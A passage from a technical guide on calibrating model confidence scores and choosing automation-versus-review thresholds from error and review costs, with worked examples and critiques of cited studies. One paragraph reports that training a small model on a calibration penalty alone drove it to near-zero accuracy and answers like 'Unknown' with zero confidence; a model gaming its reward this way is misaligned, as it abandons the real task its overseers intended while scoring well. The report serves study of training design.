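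When Sun and colleagues requested more decimal places, three in this case, the ranking got worse in all six pairs they tested. On their scale, a perfect order scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.62 to 0.66, the share of "yes" cases. GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.936 to 0.580 on the biomedical questions, which is no better than random. Adding small random amounts to the scores to break ties didn't help either. In 17 of 18 pairs, the share of cases that software could automate within an error limit stayed the same.

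Token probabilities have many more values than written confidence, and they ranked cases slightly better in the two models that provided them, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. But between 65% and 94% of the cases had scores above 0.99, which makes them hard to separate if the business software accepts thresholds only in coarse steps. Temperature scaling spreads these scores out. At a temperature of 4, 0.9990 becomes 0.85 and 0.9999 becomes 0.91. With thresholds in steps of 0.005, scaling raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could automate at an error rate of 5% or less from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so it wouldn't increase automation in software that stores exact thresholds.

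Token probabilities may be more widely available than these tests suggest. Bachar and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two of the seven models for which Sun and colleagues report none. A business should check whether the interface it uses provides them.

### Combining ten queries

A business without token probabilities can ask the model about the same case several times. The simplest score is the share of replies that give the most common answer. With ten replies to a yes-or-no question, the majority has between five and ten votes, so the score has only six possible levels. That is also the median number of levels when the model writes a single confidence score. This score also misses errors that the model repeats. If the model misapplies the shop's rule on duplicate charges, it may choose "refund request" all ten times.

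Sun and colleagues kept the ten written scores instead of counting votes. They obtained them either from ten paraphrases of the question or from ten different sub-questions, and combined them with logistic regression:

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)))

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores, and software learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled cases. The weights matter because a "yes" to a sub-question can count against the label. For "refund request", the shop might ask whether the customer wants money back and whether the card processor took the payment twice. A "yes" to the second question points to "duplicate charge", so it needs a negative weight. On the sentence questions, a plain average of the sub-question scores ranked cases worse than a random order would (0.462), while the learned combination reached 0.912.

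After temperature scaling, the combined sub-question scores had a median of 228 levels, and the largest tie shrank from 58% of cases to 3%. Ranking improved much less consistently. Sub-questions ranked cases better than a single written confidence in only four of the 25 pairs, and paraphrases did so in nine. The gains were mostly in weak models. Llama-3.1-8B, which was right on 66% of the sentence questions, improved its ranking score from 0.799 to 0.952 with paraphrases. For models with more than about 90% accuracy, combining queries lowered the score by 0.048 on average. How well sub-questions work also depends on who writes them. With GPT-4.1-mini on the biomedical questions, they lowered the score from 0.953 to 0.667, while paraphrases gave 0.960.

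Repeating only the confidence estimate helps less. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept each answer fixed, had a model estimate its confidence in that answer several times, and averaged the estimates. The Brier score improved only modestly because the model usually gave similar numbers each time.

### A second model that predicts errors

The second model that Bachar and colleagues trained estimates the probability that a moderation label is right, without extra calls to the language model. They used the token probabilities to calculate the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. They added the written confidence, both as a number and as one of five bands, and the two inconclusive answers described earlier. The second model is a ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs and penalizes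 large weights. The penalty keeps the model stable when inputs overlap, as the highest probability and the gap do. A further correction, such as isotonic regression, turns the result into a probability.

They chose the threshold that minimized this cost, where M is the cost of an error and R the cost of a review:

cost = M × missed errors + (R − M) × caught errors + R × unnecessary reviews

R was about 0.64 × M. On a set of English texts, the gap between the top two probabilities was the best single signal for GPT-4o-mini, at a cost of $132. The second model reduced the cost to $38, and reviews fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900.

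These amounts exaggerate the saving. Trusting every label without review cost $127 in the same comparison, so using the single signal was worse than no review. The formula also counts the saving from each caught error twice, since catching it removes M from the first term and subtracts M again in the second. If the business pays M for each missed error and R for each review, the published figures imply a cost of about $219 with the single signal and $123 with the second model, which is only $4 less than trusting every label. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about $130 with the second model, slightly more than trusting every label.

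The second model did find errors far more efficiently. Its 148 reviews for GPT-4o-mini caught about 100 errors, while the 331 reviews based on the gap caught about 103. But when a review costs nearly two-thirds as much as an error, even the second model's reviews save barely more than they cost.

Bachar and colleagues also artificially balanced the test data by removing many correctly labelled cases and fixing the number of errors at 150 in the text set and 45 in the video set for every language model. Trusting every label therefore cost $127 for all seven models on the text set, even though some were more accurate than others. Removing correct cases can also distort the probabilities. If a business trains on all of its incorrectly labelled cases but only half of its correctly labelled ones, a label with a 0.89 probability of being correct will appear to have a probability of 0.80, because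 the odds drop from 8:1 to 4:1. The business should therefore correct and test the score on cases in their natural proportions.

On the video set, the second model did no better than the best single signals for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-11B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered the cost from $51 to $40 by cutting reviews from 90 to 20, but it was worse than the single signals at ranking right labels above wrong ones.

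For most models, removing the token-probability measures raised costs the most, so a second model is likely to be less useful without them. Removing written confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

Damani and colleagues suggest why step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence in the moderation tests. The model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes that answer out, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities. By contrast, when they asked an ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

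### Correcting scores for new cases, and checking the correction

A correction fitted on last year's cases may not suit this year's. Dey and colleagues propose a method for a business that has labels only for the older cases. It trains a second model, called a probe, on those cases to predict whether an answer is right. It then runs the probe on new, unlabelled cases and fits an isotonic curve that maps the original scores to the probe's predictions. The live system needs only the original score and the curve.

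In six tests with two small language models and a change in difficulty, task or subject, this method lowered the average squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with an isotonic correction from the old labels. Using the probe's predictions directly worked even better in all six, because the curve discards any information in them that the score lacks. The method also keeps any consistent bias in the probe. If the probe's predictions are 0.08 too high at every score, more unlabelled cases won't remove the error.

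Dey and colleagues therefore test a new score on separate labelled cases before adopting it. Their test works like a series of bets. An imaginary stake starts at 1, and each labelled case multiplies it by

1 − s × D ÷ B

where D is the new score's squared error minus the old one's, B is the largest difference possible, and s is the fraction at risk, fixed in advance. The stake grows when the new score does better. With one candidate and a 5% limit on the chance of adopting a score that is no better, the business adopts it if the stake reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. (The full version averages the results for five values of s.) In 47,400 replays on saved data, the test led to the adoption of a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older test. Most of the adopted scores came from models that used more information than the original score.

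After adopting the score, the business checks for groups of cases in which it is still wrong. For each case, the business subtracts the score from the outcome, then averages the differences by label, customer type or document source. In the example with minutes and hours, the average difference is zero overall but −0.8 among the answers that need a conversion. Answers to the same question often share a mistake, so the formal test compares differences only between separate questions. Even if the test finds no errors, the score may still be wrong for groups defined by features the test did not include.

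More accurate confidence scores can still lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. In one experiment on mathematics problems, a new correction lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the automation rate at a threshold of 0.90 dropped from 73% to zero. In 23 of 24 comparisons using the same labels, setting a threshold directly on the original score gave lower average losses than correcting the score first. A business that only needs to sort cases may therefore not need a correction, and one that does correct its scores has to choose its threshold again.

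### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A business that runs its own model can also change how it is trained. Damani and colleagues tested the kind of reward described earlier, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the credit for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states exactly p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The reward averages 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance, so it also favours the answer most likely to be right.

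A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. AUROC in the table measures ranking, and 0.50 is equal to chance.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets | AUROC on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
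| Same model, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the new reward made calibration very good on the familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Unlike correcting existing scores, it also improved ranking. On other question sets the ECE was still 0.21, too large to treat a stated 90% as a nine-in-ten chance of being correct. The second model did nearly as well on the familiar questions and doesn't require retraining the first. On mathematics problems it ranked answers better than the model trained with the new reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

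The balance between the reward for right answers and the calibration penalty matters. Under the calibration penalty alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, averages −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model on the penalty alone drove its accuracy to nearly zero on every question set. If the reward for right answers is kept but the penalty is doubled, a wrong answer with zero confidence still scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than a 50% chance of being right. On one set, doubling the penalty cut accuracy on hard questions from 21% to under 10%, and some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another set it made almost no difference.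 The experiments used only small models, of up to about 4 billion parameters.

Other methods change what training scores. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence stated during reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples several answers instead of asking for a stated confidence. It rewards agreement among the right answers and disagreement among the wrong ones, which should make agreement a better confidence score.

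For fixed categories, a business can also train a small classifier on its own decisions. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes one that sends court communications to the right unit of a public legal office. The model reads a description of each unit and gives every option a probability, including "none of these". Since the right answers are known, training can penalize wrong probabilities directly, without a reward for written confidence. A first version agreed with the office's existing language model on 91% of held-out documents. This agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the existing model also makes mistakes. The company team that designed the classifier has left its evaluation on real data to a later paper.

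### Choosing a method

The first step is to label a sample of cases, because a business can't tell whether any of these scores is right without labelled cases. The choice of score then depends mostly on whether the business has access to token probabilities and on how accurate the model is.

| Situation | Method to try first | Calls per case | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities available | Token probability with temperature scaling | 1 | Hardly changes the order of cases |
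| Written confidence only, accuracy above about 90% | Written confidence, with accuracy measured at each value | 1 | Only a few thresholds |
| Written confidence only, accuracy below about 85% | Ten paraphrases combined by logistic regression | 10 | Cost, and no gain for some models |
| Several signals and at least several hundred labelled cases | Second model that predicts errors | 1 | Needs testing on the natural mix of cases |
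| Own model and thousands of labelled cases | Training with a reward for accuracy and calibration | 1 | Weaker calibration on unfamiliar tasks |

The 85% and 90% limits come from Sun and colleagues' results on yes-or-no questions in English, and a business whose model falls between them needs to test both options. With only six written confidence values, isotonic regression does little more than list the accuracy at each value, which a business can do in a spreadsheet. Ten calls per case turn 100,000 emails into a million requests, so a business with a strong model should pay for them only if its few available thresholds are too far apart for its purposes. If reviewers need to see why a score is low, sub-questions may be worth somewhat worse ranking, because a person can check the answer to each one.

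## How to set the threshold from the costs of errors and of review

A well-calibrated score gives the chance that a label is right. A business must weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a review to decide how high that chance should be before software acts alone.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a label is right, L the average loss from acting on a wrong label and c the cost of a review. Acting automatically costs nothing if the label is right and L if it is wrong, so it costs (1 − p) × L on average. If reviewers find every error, a review costs c whatever the label. Acting automatically is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × L ≤ c, which gives

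break-even probability = 1 − c ÷ L

If a review costs c = $4 and an error costs L = $20, the break-even probability that a label is correct is 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 0.80. At that probability, one label in five is wrong, so the average loss without review is 0.2 × $20 = $4, the same as the cost of a review. This is Chow's rule with c ÷ L as the cost of a rejection. Only the ratio matters, so a business can measure both costs in dollars or in minutes of work. Both are extra costs compared with a correct automatic action, so the business subtracts any cost of that action from both.

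Sayin and colleagues derive the same threshold by scoring a model's value. They count a correct automatic answer as 1, a review as 0 and an error as −k, and automate answers when confidence is above k ÷ (k + 1). In the example, a correct answer saves a $4 review and an error costs $16 more than a review, so k is 4 and the threshold is again 0.80. They also point out that a company that chooses its model by accuracy alone implicitly sets the relative cost of errors to zero.

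The break-even probability is lower than one half when a review costs more than half as much as an error. If a review costs $12 and an error $20, the break-even probability is 0.40, so acting on a label that is probably wrong can cost less than having someone review it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* excludes this case by assuming that a rejection costs less than half as much as an error, which may not hold for a business.

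A single L is an average over different mistakes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers the general case, with a separate loss for each combination of true and assigned label and one fixed cost for a rejection. Suppose the online shop loses $15 if it treats a duplicate charge as a refund request, but $150 if it pays a refund to someone who only asked about a delivery. Two emails each have a 0.90 probability of being refund requests. The first has a 0.10 probability of being a duplicate charge, so acting on it costs 0.10 × $15 = $1.50 on average. The second has a 0.02 probability of being a duplicate charge and 0.08 of being a delivery question, so acting on it costs 0.02 × $15 + 0.08 × $150 = $12.30 on average. If a review costs $4, software should handle the first email and a person should handle the second, even though both have the same score. This calculation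 needs a calibrated probability for every label, which few businesses have. A workable compromise is to set a separate L for each assigned label.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong labels. If they miss a share m of the errors they see and never spoil a right label, a review costs c plus the loss from the errors that get through, (1 − p) × m × L. Setting this equal to (1 − p) × L gives

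break-even probability = 1 − c ÷ ((1 − m) × L)

The threshold falls as m rises, because a review that catches fewer errors is worth less. Suppose the shop uses the same model for two workflows. In one, software pays the refund, and an error costs $200. In the other, the software only forwards the email to a team, and an error costs $20. A review costs $4, and reviewers miss 30% of errors.

| Workflow | Break-even if reviewers catch everything | Break-even if they miss 30% | Cost of acting at p = 0.90 | Cost of review at p = 0.90 |
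|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software pays the refund | 0.98 | 0.97 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Software forwards the email | 0.80 | 0.71 | $2.00 | $4.60 |

An email with a 0.90 probability should therefore go to a person in the first workflow and be handled automatically in the second. If an error cost only $5, reviewers could save at most 0.7 × $5 = $3.50 per case, which is less than the review costs, so the shop should automate everything.

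Lonkar uses a different assumption, that a reviewed field has a fixed probability r of still being wrong, whatever the model's score. The break-even probability is then

1 − r − c ÷ L

With r = 0.02, the threshold is 0.96 for refunds and 0.78 for forwarding. A fixed r makes sense when the reviewer classifies the email without seeing the model's suggestion, because the reviewer's error rate then doesn't depend on the model. When the reviewer checks a suggested label, the remaining errors are mostly the model's and become rarer as p rises, so the formula with m fits better. The two are easy to confuse, and a shop that entered its 30% miss rate as r instead of m would get a threshold of 0.68 for refunds instead of 0.97.

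Both formulas are special cases of one that also counts damage by reviewers. If they change a share b of the right labels to wrong ones, the break-even probability is

(1 − m − c ÷ L) ÷ (1 − m + b)

When b = 0, this reduces to the formula for missed errors, and when m and b both equal r, it reduces to Lonkar's formula. Even a small b matters at a high threshold. If reviewers wrongly change one correct label in a hundred, the refund threshold drops from 0.97 to 0.96, because cases at that level have far more correct labels for reviewers to change than wrong ones for them to fix.

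*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that, if a reviewer's accuracy is the same on every case, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. In the paper's simulation, the model was right on 93% of those cases. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the whole system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The model was so accurate on the reviewed cases because the rule sent many of them to review because a miss would be costly, even when an error was unlikely.

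### Two thresholds for yes-or-no decisions

For a yes-or-no question, the two kinds of error often have very different costs. Let q be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Clearing it automatically costs q × (cost of a miss) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). If reviewers are reliable, comparing each with the cost of a review gives two thresholds:

clear the payment if q is below c ÷ (cost of a miss)

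block the payment if q is above 1 − c ÷ (cost of a false alarm)

If a review costs $5, a miss costs $500 and a false alarm costs $50, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.90. People review the payments that score between them.

| Probability of fraud | Clear | Block | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $2.50 | $49.75 | $5.00 | clear |
| 0.30 | $150.00 | $35.00 | $5.00 | review |
| 0.95 | $475.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 | block |

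The gap between the thresholds narrows as reviews get more expensive, and in this example it closes at about $45 per review. Above that price, the cheapest policy is to block every payment with a q above 50 ÷ (500 + 50) ≈ 0.09 and clear the rest. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) starts from this single threshold and derives the highest review cost at which sending ambiguous cases to people still saves money. For a whole workflow, that limit is the total loss from errors that review prevents, divided by the number of cases reviewed.

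The single threshold is worth trying first. Yu and colleagues had a model predict whether the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 units, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. Using the model's labels without review cost about 2.6 units a day, judging by the savings they report. Lowering the cutoff for a warning, still without review, reduced this to 0.596. Adding perfect reviewers and applying Chow's rule to the model's own probabilities reduced it to 0.416. Most of the saving came from lowering the cutoff to account for the cost of a miss, and reviewers added a smaller but useful part.

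Yu and colleagues also tried a second model that combined six groups of signals to estimate the chance of an error. It ranked errors slightly better than the first model's own confidence, but the total cost was higher, at 0.567. The rule accepts a "safe" day without review only if the estimated probability of error is below 0.01, but the second model had learned from only about 100 errors. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. A business with very expensive errors has the same difficulty, because its threshold falls in the range where it has the fewest errors to learn from.

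Muric and Minton instead start from the number of reviews a business can afford and choose the two thresholds that give the best results within that number. If all errors count equally, reviewing a case with probability q prevents an error with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller, so the most useful cases to review are those closest to 0.5. This is no longer true when errors have unequal costs. In the fraud example, a review saves the most at a q of about 0.09. After paying for the review, the business saves roughly $40 there and only $20 at 0.5.

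The researchers simulated 10,000 cases with 900 pairs of thresholds and several distributions of scores. They measured quality with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found. When scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases allowed an F1 of at most about 0.93. In every simulation, the gain from each extra review shrank as the number of reviews grew. The researchers' own system for matching duplicate records had much more extreme scores and reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed.

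That last result is an estimate, because Muric and Minton had no correct labels for those pairs. They calculated the errors from the scores, assuming that the scores were perfectly calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes. Their formal objective counts only the true "yes" cases found, so software could maximize it by answering "yes" to everything. A business that uses the method should instead count all correct decisions, as they suggest in a footnote, or minimize cost, which they leave to future work.

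### A test on 47,837 IT tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested cost-based thresholds on a public collection of 47,837 IT support tickets from employees. Each ticket belongs to one of eight categories, such as hardware, access or purchase. Gupta trained four classifiers on 33,486 tickets, chose their thresholds on another 4,784 and measured the results on the remaining 9,567. Gupta set the cost of a correct automatic route at 0, a review at 1 and a wrong route at 5, so the break-even probability was 1 − 1 ÷ 5 = 0.80.

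The main results are for logistic regression on word frequencies, an old and simple method. Gupta compared five thresholds on the calibration set, and 0.60 had the lowest cost. On the test set it was again the cheapest of the five:

| Threshold | Cost per ticket | Saving compared with automating everything | Automation rate | Accuracy of automated tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (automate everything) | 0.763 | – | 100% | 84.7% |
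| 0.50 | 0.510 | 33.1% | 81.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.472 | 38.1% | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.494 | 35.2% | 60.1% | 96.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.556 | 27.2% | 48.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.673 | 11.8% | 33.7% | 99.4% |

The 38.1% saving has a 95% confidence interval of 35.7% to 40.4%. The share of tickets routed wrongly fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. Using the threshold also cost less than half as much as reviewing every ticket, which would have cost 1 per ticket.

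The saving depends on Gupta's assumption that every reviewed ticket ends up in the right place. If reviewers missed 30% of the wrong labels, the cost at a threshold of 0.60 would rise to about 0.65, and the saving would shrink to about 15%. A threshold of 0.50 would then cost slightly less.

### Why 0.60 was cheaper than 0.80

The best threshold was far below the break-even probability because the classifier's scores understated its accuracy. Subtracting neighbouring rows of Gupta's results, as with the shop's 200 added emails, gives the accuracy in each range of scores. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 automates another 10.4% of all tickets, about 85% of which were classified correctly.

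| Score | Share of tickets | Share right (approx.) | Cost of automating one ticket | Cost of reviewing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 33.7% | 99% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 15.0% | 96% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 11.4% | 91% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.4% | 85% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10.5% | 73% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | 19.0% | 53% | 2.3 | 1 |

Tickets scored from 0.6 to 0.7 were classified correctly more often than the required 80%, and those scored from 0.5 to 0.6 less often. The break-even rule holds for the true probability that a classification is correct, not for the raw score. Setting the raw-score threshold at 0.80 would have cost 0.556 per ticket, 18% more than necessary.

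To avoid this mistake, a business can either correct the score first and use the break-even probability as the threshold, or keep the raw score and search labelled cases for the threshold with the lowest total cost, as Gupta did. The search usually gave lower losses in Dey and colleagues' comparisons, but a corrected score is more convenient if costs change often, because the business can calculate the new threshold without another search.

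The best threshold depends on the model, even when the costs are the same. For the other three classifiers, it was 0.60 for a random forest, 0.70 for a support vector machine and 0.90 for DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained further on the tickets. The savings were similar, between 35.5% and 37.3%. DistilBERT had the smallest percentage saving but the lowest cost, at 0.396 per ticket, because it made fewer errors to begin with. A company comparing models should therefore look at the cost per case rather than the percentage saving.

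A finer search doesn't necessarily help. When Gupta tried 99 thresholds for logistic regression instead of five, 0.65 did best on the calibration set but had a slightly higher cost on the test set than 0.60 (0.482 against 0.472). Using the gap between the two highest probabilities as the score gave a cost of 0.467. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### The same tickets under other costs

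Gupta then repeated the search for logistic regression with 16 combinations of costs. Each cell shows the chosen threshold, with the break-even probability in brackets.

| Cost of a review | Error costs 2 | Error costs 5 | Error costs 10 | Error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 (0.75) | 0.71 (0.90) | 0.79 (0.95) | 0.88 (0.975) |
| 1.0 | 0.39 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.71 (0.90) | 0.79 (0.95) |
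| 1.5 | 0.22 (0.25) | 0.53 (0.70) | 0.65 (0.85) | 0.79 (0.925) |
| 2.0 | automate all (0) | 0.42 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.71 (0.90) |

Combinations with the same ratio of error cost to review cost got the same threshold, such as 0.71 whenever an error cost ten times as much as a review. Every chosen threshold was below the break-even probability, again because the scores were too low.

In 14 of the 16 combinations, the chosen policy cost less on the test set than both automating everything and reviewing everything. When a review and an error cost the same, the search correctly selected full automation. When a review cost 1.5 and an error cost 2, the chosen threshold cost 0.2% more than full automation. Savings were largest, at up to 47%, where neither simple policy was clearly better.

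### Language models on the IT tickets

Gupta also had four language models classify 1,000 of the test tickets and output a confidence score with each answer. Each model was tested once without examples and once with three examples per category. The most accurate of these eight setups, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, classified 47.7% of the tickets correctly, compared with 87.9% for DistilBERT on the same tickets.

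All eight setups were badly overconfident. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave a confidence of 1.000 to every ticket, although only 45.9% of its labels were right. Any threshold on that raw confidence would let software route all 1,000 tickets, at an average cost per ticket of 0.541 × 5 = 2.7, nearly three times the cost of having people sort them all.

Gupta corrected the scores with isotonic regression, fitted on 500 other tickets for each setup. Calibration error fell from 0.33–0.59 to 0.01–0.05, but ranking hardly changed. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction replaced 1.000 with 0.480 on every ticket. The new score is close to the true accuracy, but it can't be used to sort the tickets because it is the same for all of them.

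At the break-even probability of 0.80, seven of the eight setups automated nothing. Haiku with examples automated 19 of 1,000 tickets, all correctly, which lowered the cost from 1 to 0.981. With so few tickets, the true accuracy could be as low as 82%, barely above break-even. The correction was still worthwhile because it kept software from acting on labels that were wrong more than half the time.

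These results are weak evidence of what language models can do with IT tickets. Gupta tested four small models in May 2026 and gave them the category names and at most 24 examples, but no definitions. "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" are hard to tell apart by name alone, whereas the trained classifiers had learned the difference from tens of thousands of tickets. One setup also lost 15% of its answers because the model used up its word limit on an introduction. A stronger model with a proper guide to the categories could do much better.

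The costs of 0, 1 and 5 are illustrative too, and all the tickets come from one public collection. Gupta divided them at random instead of by date, so the results don't show how a threshold chosen on last year's tickets would perform this year.

### How to estimate the two costs

The cost of a review, c, is easier to measure than the cost of an error. The business times a sample of reviews and multiplies the average time by the hourly cost of staff. A five-minute review at $48 an hour costs $4. If waiting for review delays a customer's answer, c also includes the cost of that delay. General industry averages are a poor substitute for this measurement. Gupta quotes an average of $17.19 for a phone call to a North American IT service desk, but that is the cost of a whole ticket, and choosing the right queue is only a small part of the work.

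To estimate L, the business can trace a sample of past errors and record what followed each one. Invented figures for the shop's refund workflow could look like this:

| Consequence of a wrong refund | How often it follows | Cost when it does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff correct the records and write to the customer (30 minutes) | 100% | $24 | $24 |
| The shop can't recover the money | 40% | $300 | $120 |
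| The card processor charges a dispute fee | 50% | $40 | $20 |
| The customer stops buying | 10% | $360 in lost profit | $36 |
| Total | | | $200 |

An email forwarded to the wrong team has only the first and last kinds of cost, and both are much smaller. The team spends ten minutes ($8) before passing the email on, and the late reply costs an average of $12 in vouchers and lost customers. If a person has to sort the email again, L includes the cost of that review.

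Lonkar lists four parts of the loss: severity, reversibility, the chance that someone will notice the error, and the chance that anyone will use the wrong value. Reversibility often makes the largest difference, and a business can change it. If the shop held each refund for a day and could cancel wrong ones before the money left, the $120 for unrecovered payments would disappear and L would fall to $80. With the same reviewers, the threshold would drop from 0.97 to 0.93.

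The cost of lost customers is the hardest part to estimate, so it makes sense to calculate the threshold for a range of values. If L is between $100 and $400, the refund threshold is between 0.94 and 0.986. An email right at the lower threshold is four times as likely to be misclassified as one right at the higher threshold (5.7% against 1.4%). If the labelled cases show that few emails fall between the two, a better estimate of L isn't worth the effort.

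Sometimes L varies so much that a single average is misleading. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) accounts for each transaction's value by setting a value limit for each region of the model's output, so the same output can lead to an automatic decision on a small transaction and a rejection on a large one. In the shop's case, L would be $80 plus 40% of the refund, so the threshold would be about 0.935 for a $20 refund and 0.994 for a $2,000 one.

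### Vendors' default thresholds

Many businesses start from a threshold suggested by their software supplier. *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a guide from Nyckel, which sells classification software, recommends starting at 0.75 for product tags, 0.85 for support tickets, 0.90 for content moderation and 0.95 for action against fraud. The order is sensible because the threshold rises with the cost of an error.

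Fixed thresholds such as 0.85 and 0.95 don't account for the cost of a review. With calibrated scores and reliable reviewers, 0.85 is right only if an error costs about 6.7 times as much as a review, and 0.95 only if it costs 20 times as much. The scores may also not be calibrated. On Gupta's tickets, a threshold of 0.85 would have been too high for logistic regression, costing roughly 0.6 per ticket instead of 0.47. With GPT-4o-mini's raw confidence, the same threshold would have let every ticket through without review.

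UiPath calculates its suggested thresholds from the customer's own labelled emails, which avoids the calibration problem. It offers three for each label, called High Recall, Balanced and High Precision. Recall is the share of emails needing the label that receive it, and precision is the share of emails receiving the label that need it. In UiPath's example, the High Recall threshold of 17% gives 100% recall and 84% precision, the Balanced threshold of 39.8% gives 92% for both, and the High Precision threshold of 68.7% gives 85% recall and 100% precision.

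For 100 emails that need the label, the three thresholds lead to these errors and costs:

| Threshold | Missed emails | Wrongly labelled emails | Cost if a miss costs $50 and a wrong label $5 | Cost if a miss costs $5 and a wrong label $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0 | 19 | $95 | $950 |
| 39.8% | 8 | 8 | $440 | $440 |
| 68.7% | 15 | 0 | $750 | $75 |

The balanced threshold isn't the cheapest under either set of costs. It would be the cheapest of the three only if a miss cost between about 1.1 and 1.4 times as much as a wrong label. UiPath advises customers to choose a threshold for each label according to which error would hurt the business more. If they estimate the cost of a miss and of a wrong label, they can calculate which threshold is cheapest.

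### When the costs have no credible price

Some errors are too rare or too serious for an average loss to mean much. A wrongly rejected medical claim can harm a patient, and a missed report of child abuse can leave a child in danger. If estimates of L range from $1,000 to $100,000, the maximum error probability under the refund formula, with a $4 review and a 30% miss rate, ranges from 1 in 175 to 1 in 17,500. With a few thousand labelled cases, a business could test whether its classifier meets the 1 in 175 limit, but it could hardly test the 1 in 17,500 limit.

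Lonkar recommends estimating the cost of errors in money only where evidence supports the estimate. Otherwise, the business should sort errors into severity classes and report how often each class occurs. Lonkar's scale runs from C0 for cosmetic errors to C4 for errors that affect safety, compliance or legal duties. The class depends on how people use the information, so a wrong date may be C2 in a search index but C4 if it determines a filing deadline. The business also has to count serious errors separately, because many correct minor fields can hide them in a weighted average. For the most serious classes, it sets a maximum error rate in advance instead of a price.

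The break-even formula can still expose a threshold that is clearly too low. Solving it for L gives

L = c ÷ ((1 − m) × (1 − threshold))

If a review costs $4 and reviewers miss 30% of errors, a manager who proposes a threshold of 0.95 is treating each error as a loss of about $114. A wrongly rejected medical claim clearly costs more than that, even if the exact amount is unknown.

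## How to test a threshold against an error limit and reviewer capacity

If a business can't credibly estimate what an error costs, it can set a maximum error rate for automated classifications and look for the lowest threshold that meets that limit. Gillman's *Decision Criteria for Using Automated Coding in Survey Processing* lists the acceptable error rate among the questions to settle before automating.

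A limit of 2% also needs a confidence level, because the business only measures a sample. In the shop's example, 14 of the 700 emails automated at a threshold of 0.9 had a wrong label, or 2%. But a true error rate of 3% would produce 14 errors or fewer about 7% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound is the true rate at which the chance of 14 errors or fewer falls to 5%, here about 3.1%. Lonkar compares this bound, not the observed rate, with the limit. To pass a 2% limit on this test, the shop could have at most 7 errors in 700 emails.

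Lonkar also sets a separate limit for each kind of serious error, such as wrong amounts, signs or currencies, and the system must meet every limit. If signs instead counted for 10% of a weighted average, a system that got every sign wrong and everything else right would score 0.90 and rank above one that got 85% of the signs and 85% of everything else right.

### Choose on one set, measure on another

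The test has five steps:

1. Write down the limit, the confidence level and the kinds of case they cover.
2. Choose the threshold on the calibration set.
3. Freeze the threshold, together with the model version, the prompt, the list of labels and any correction of the scores.
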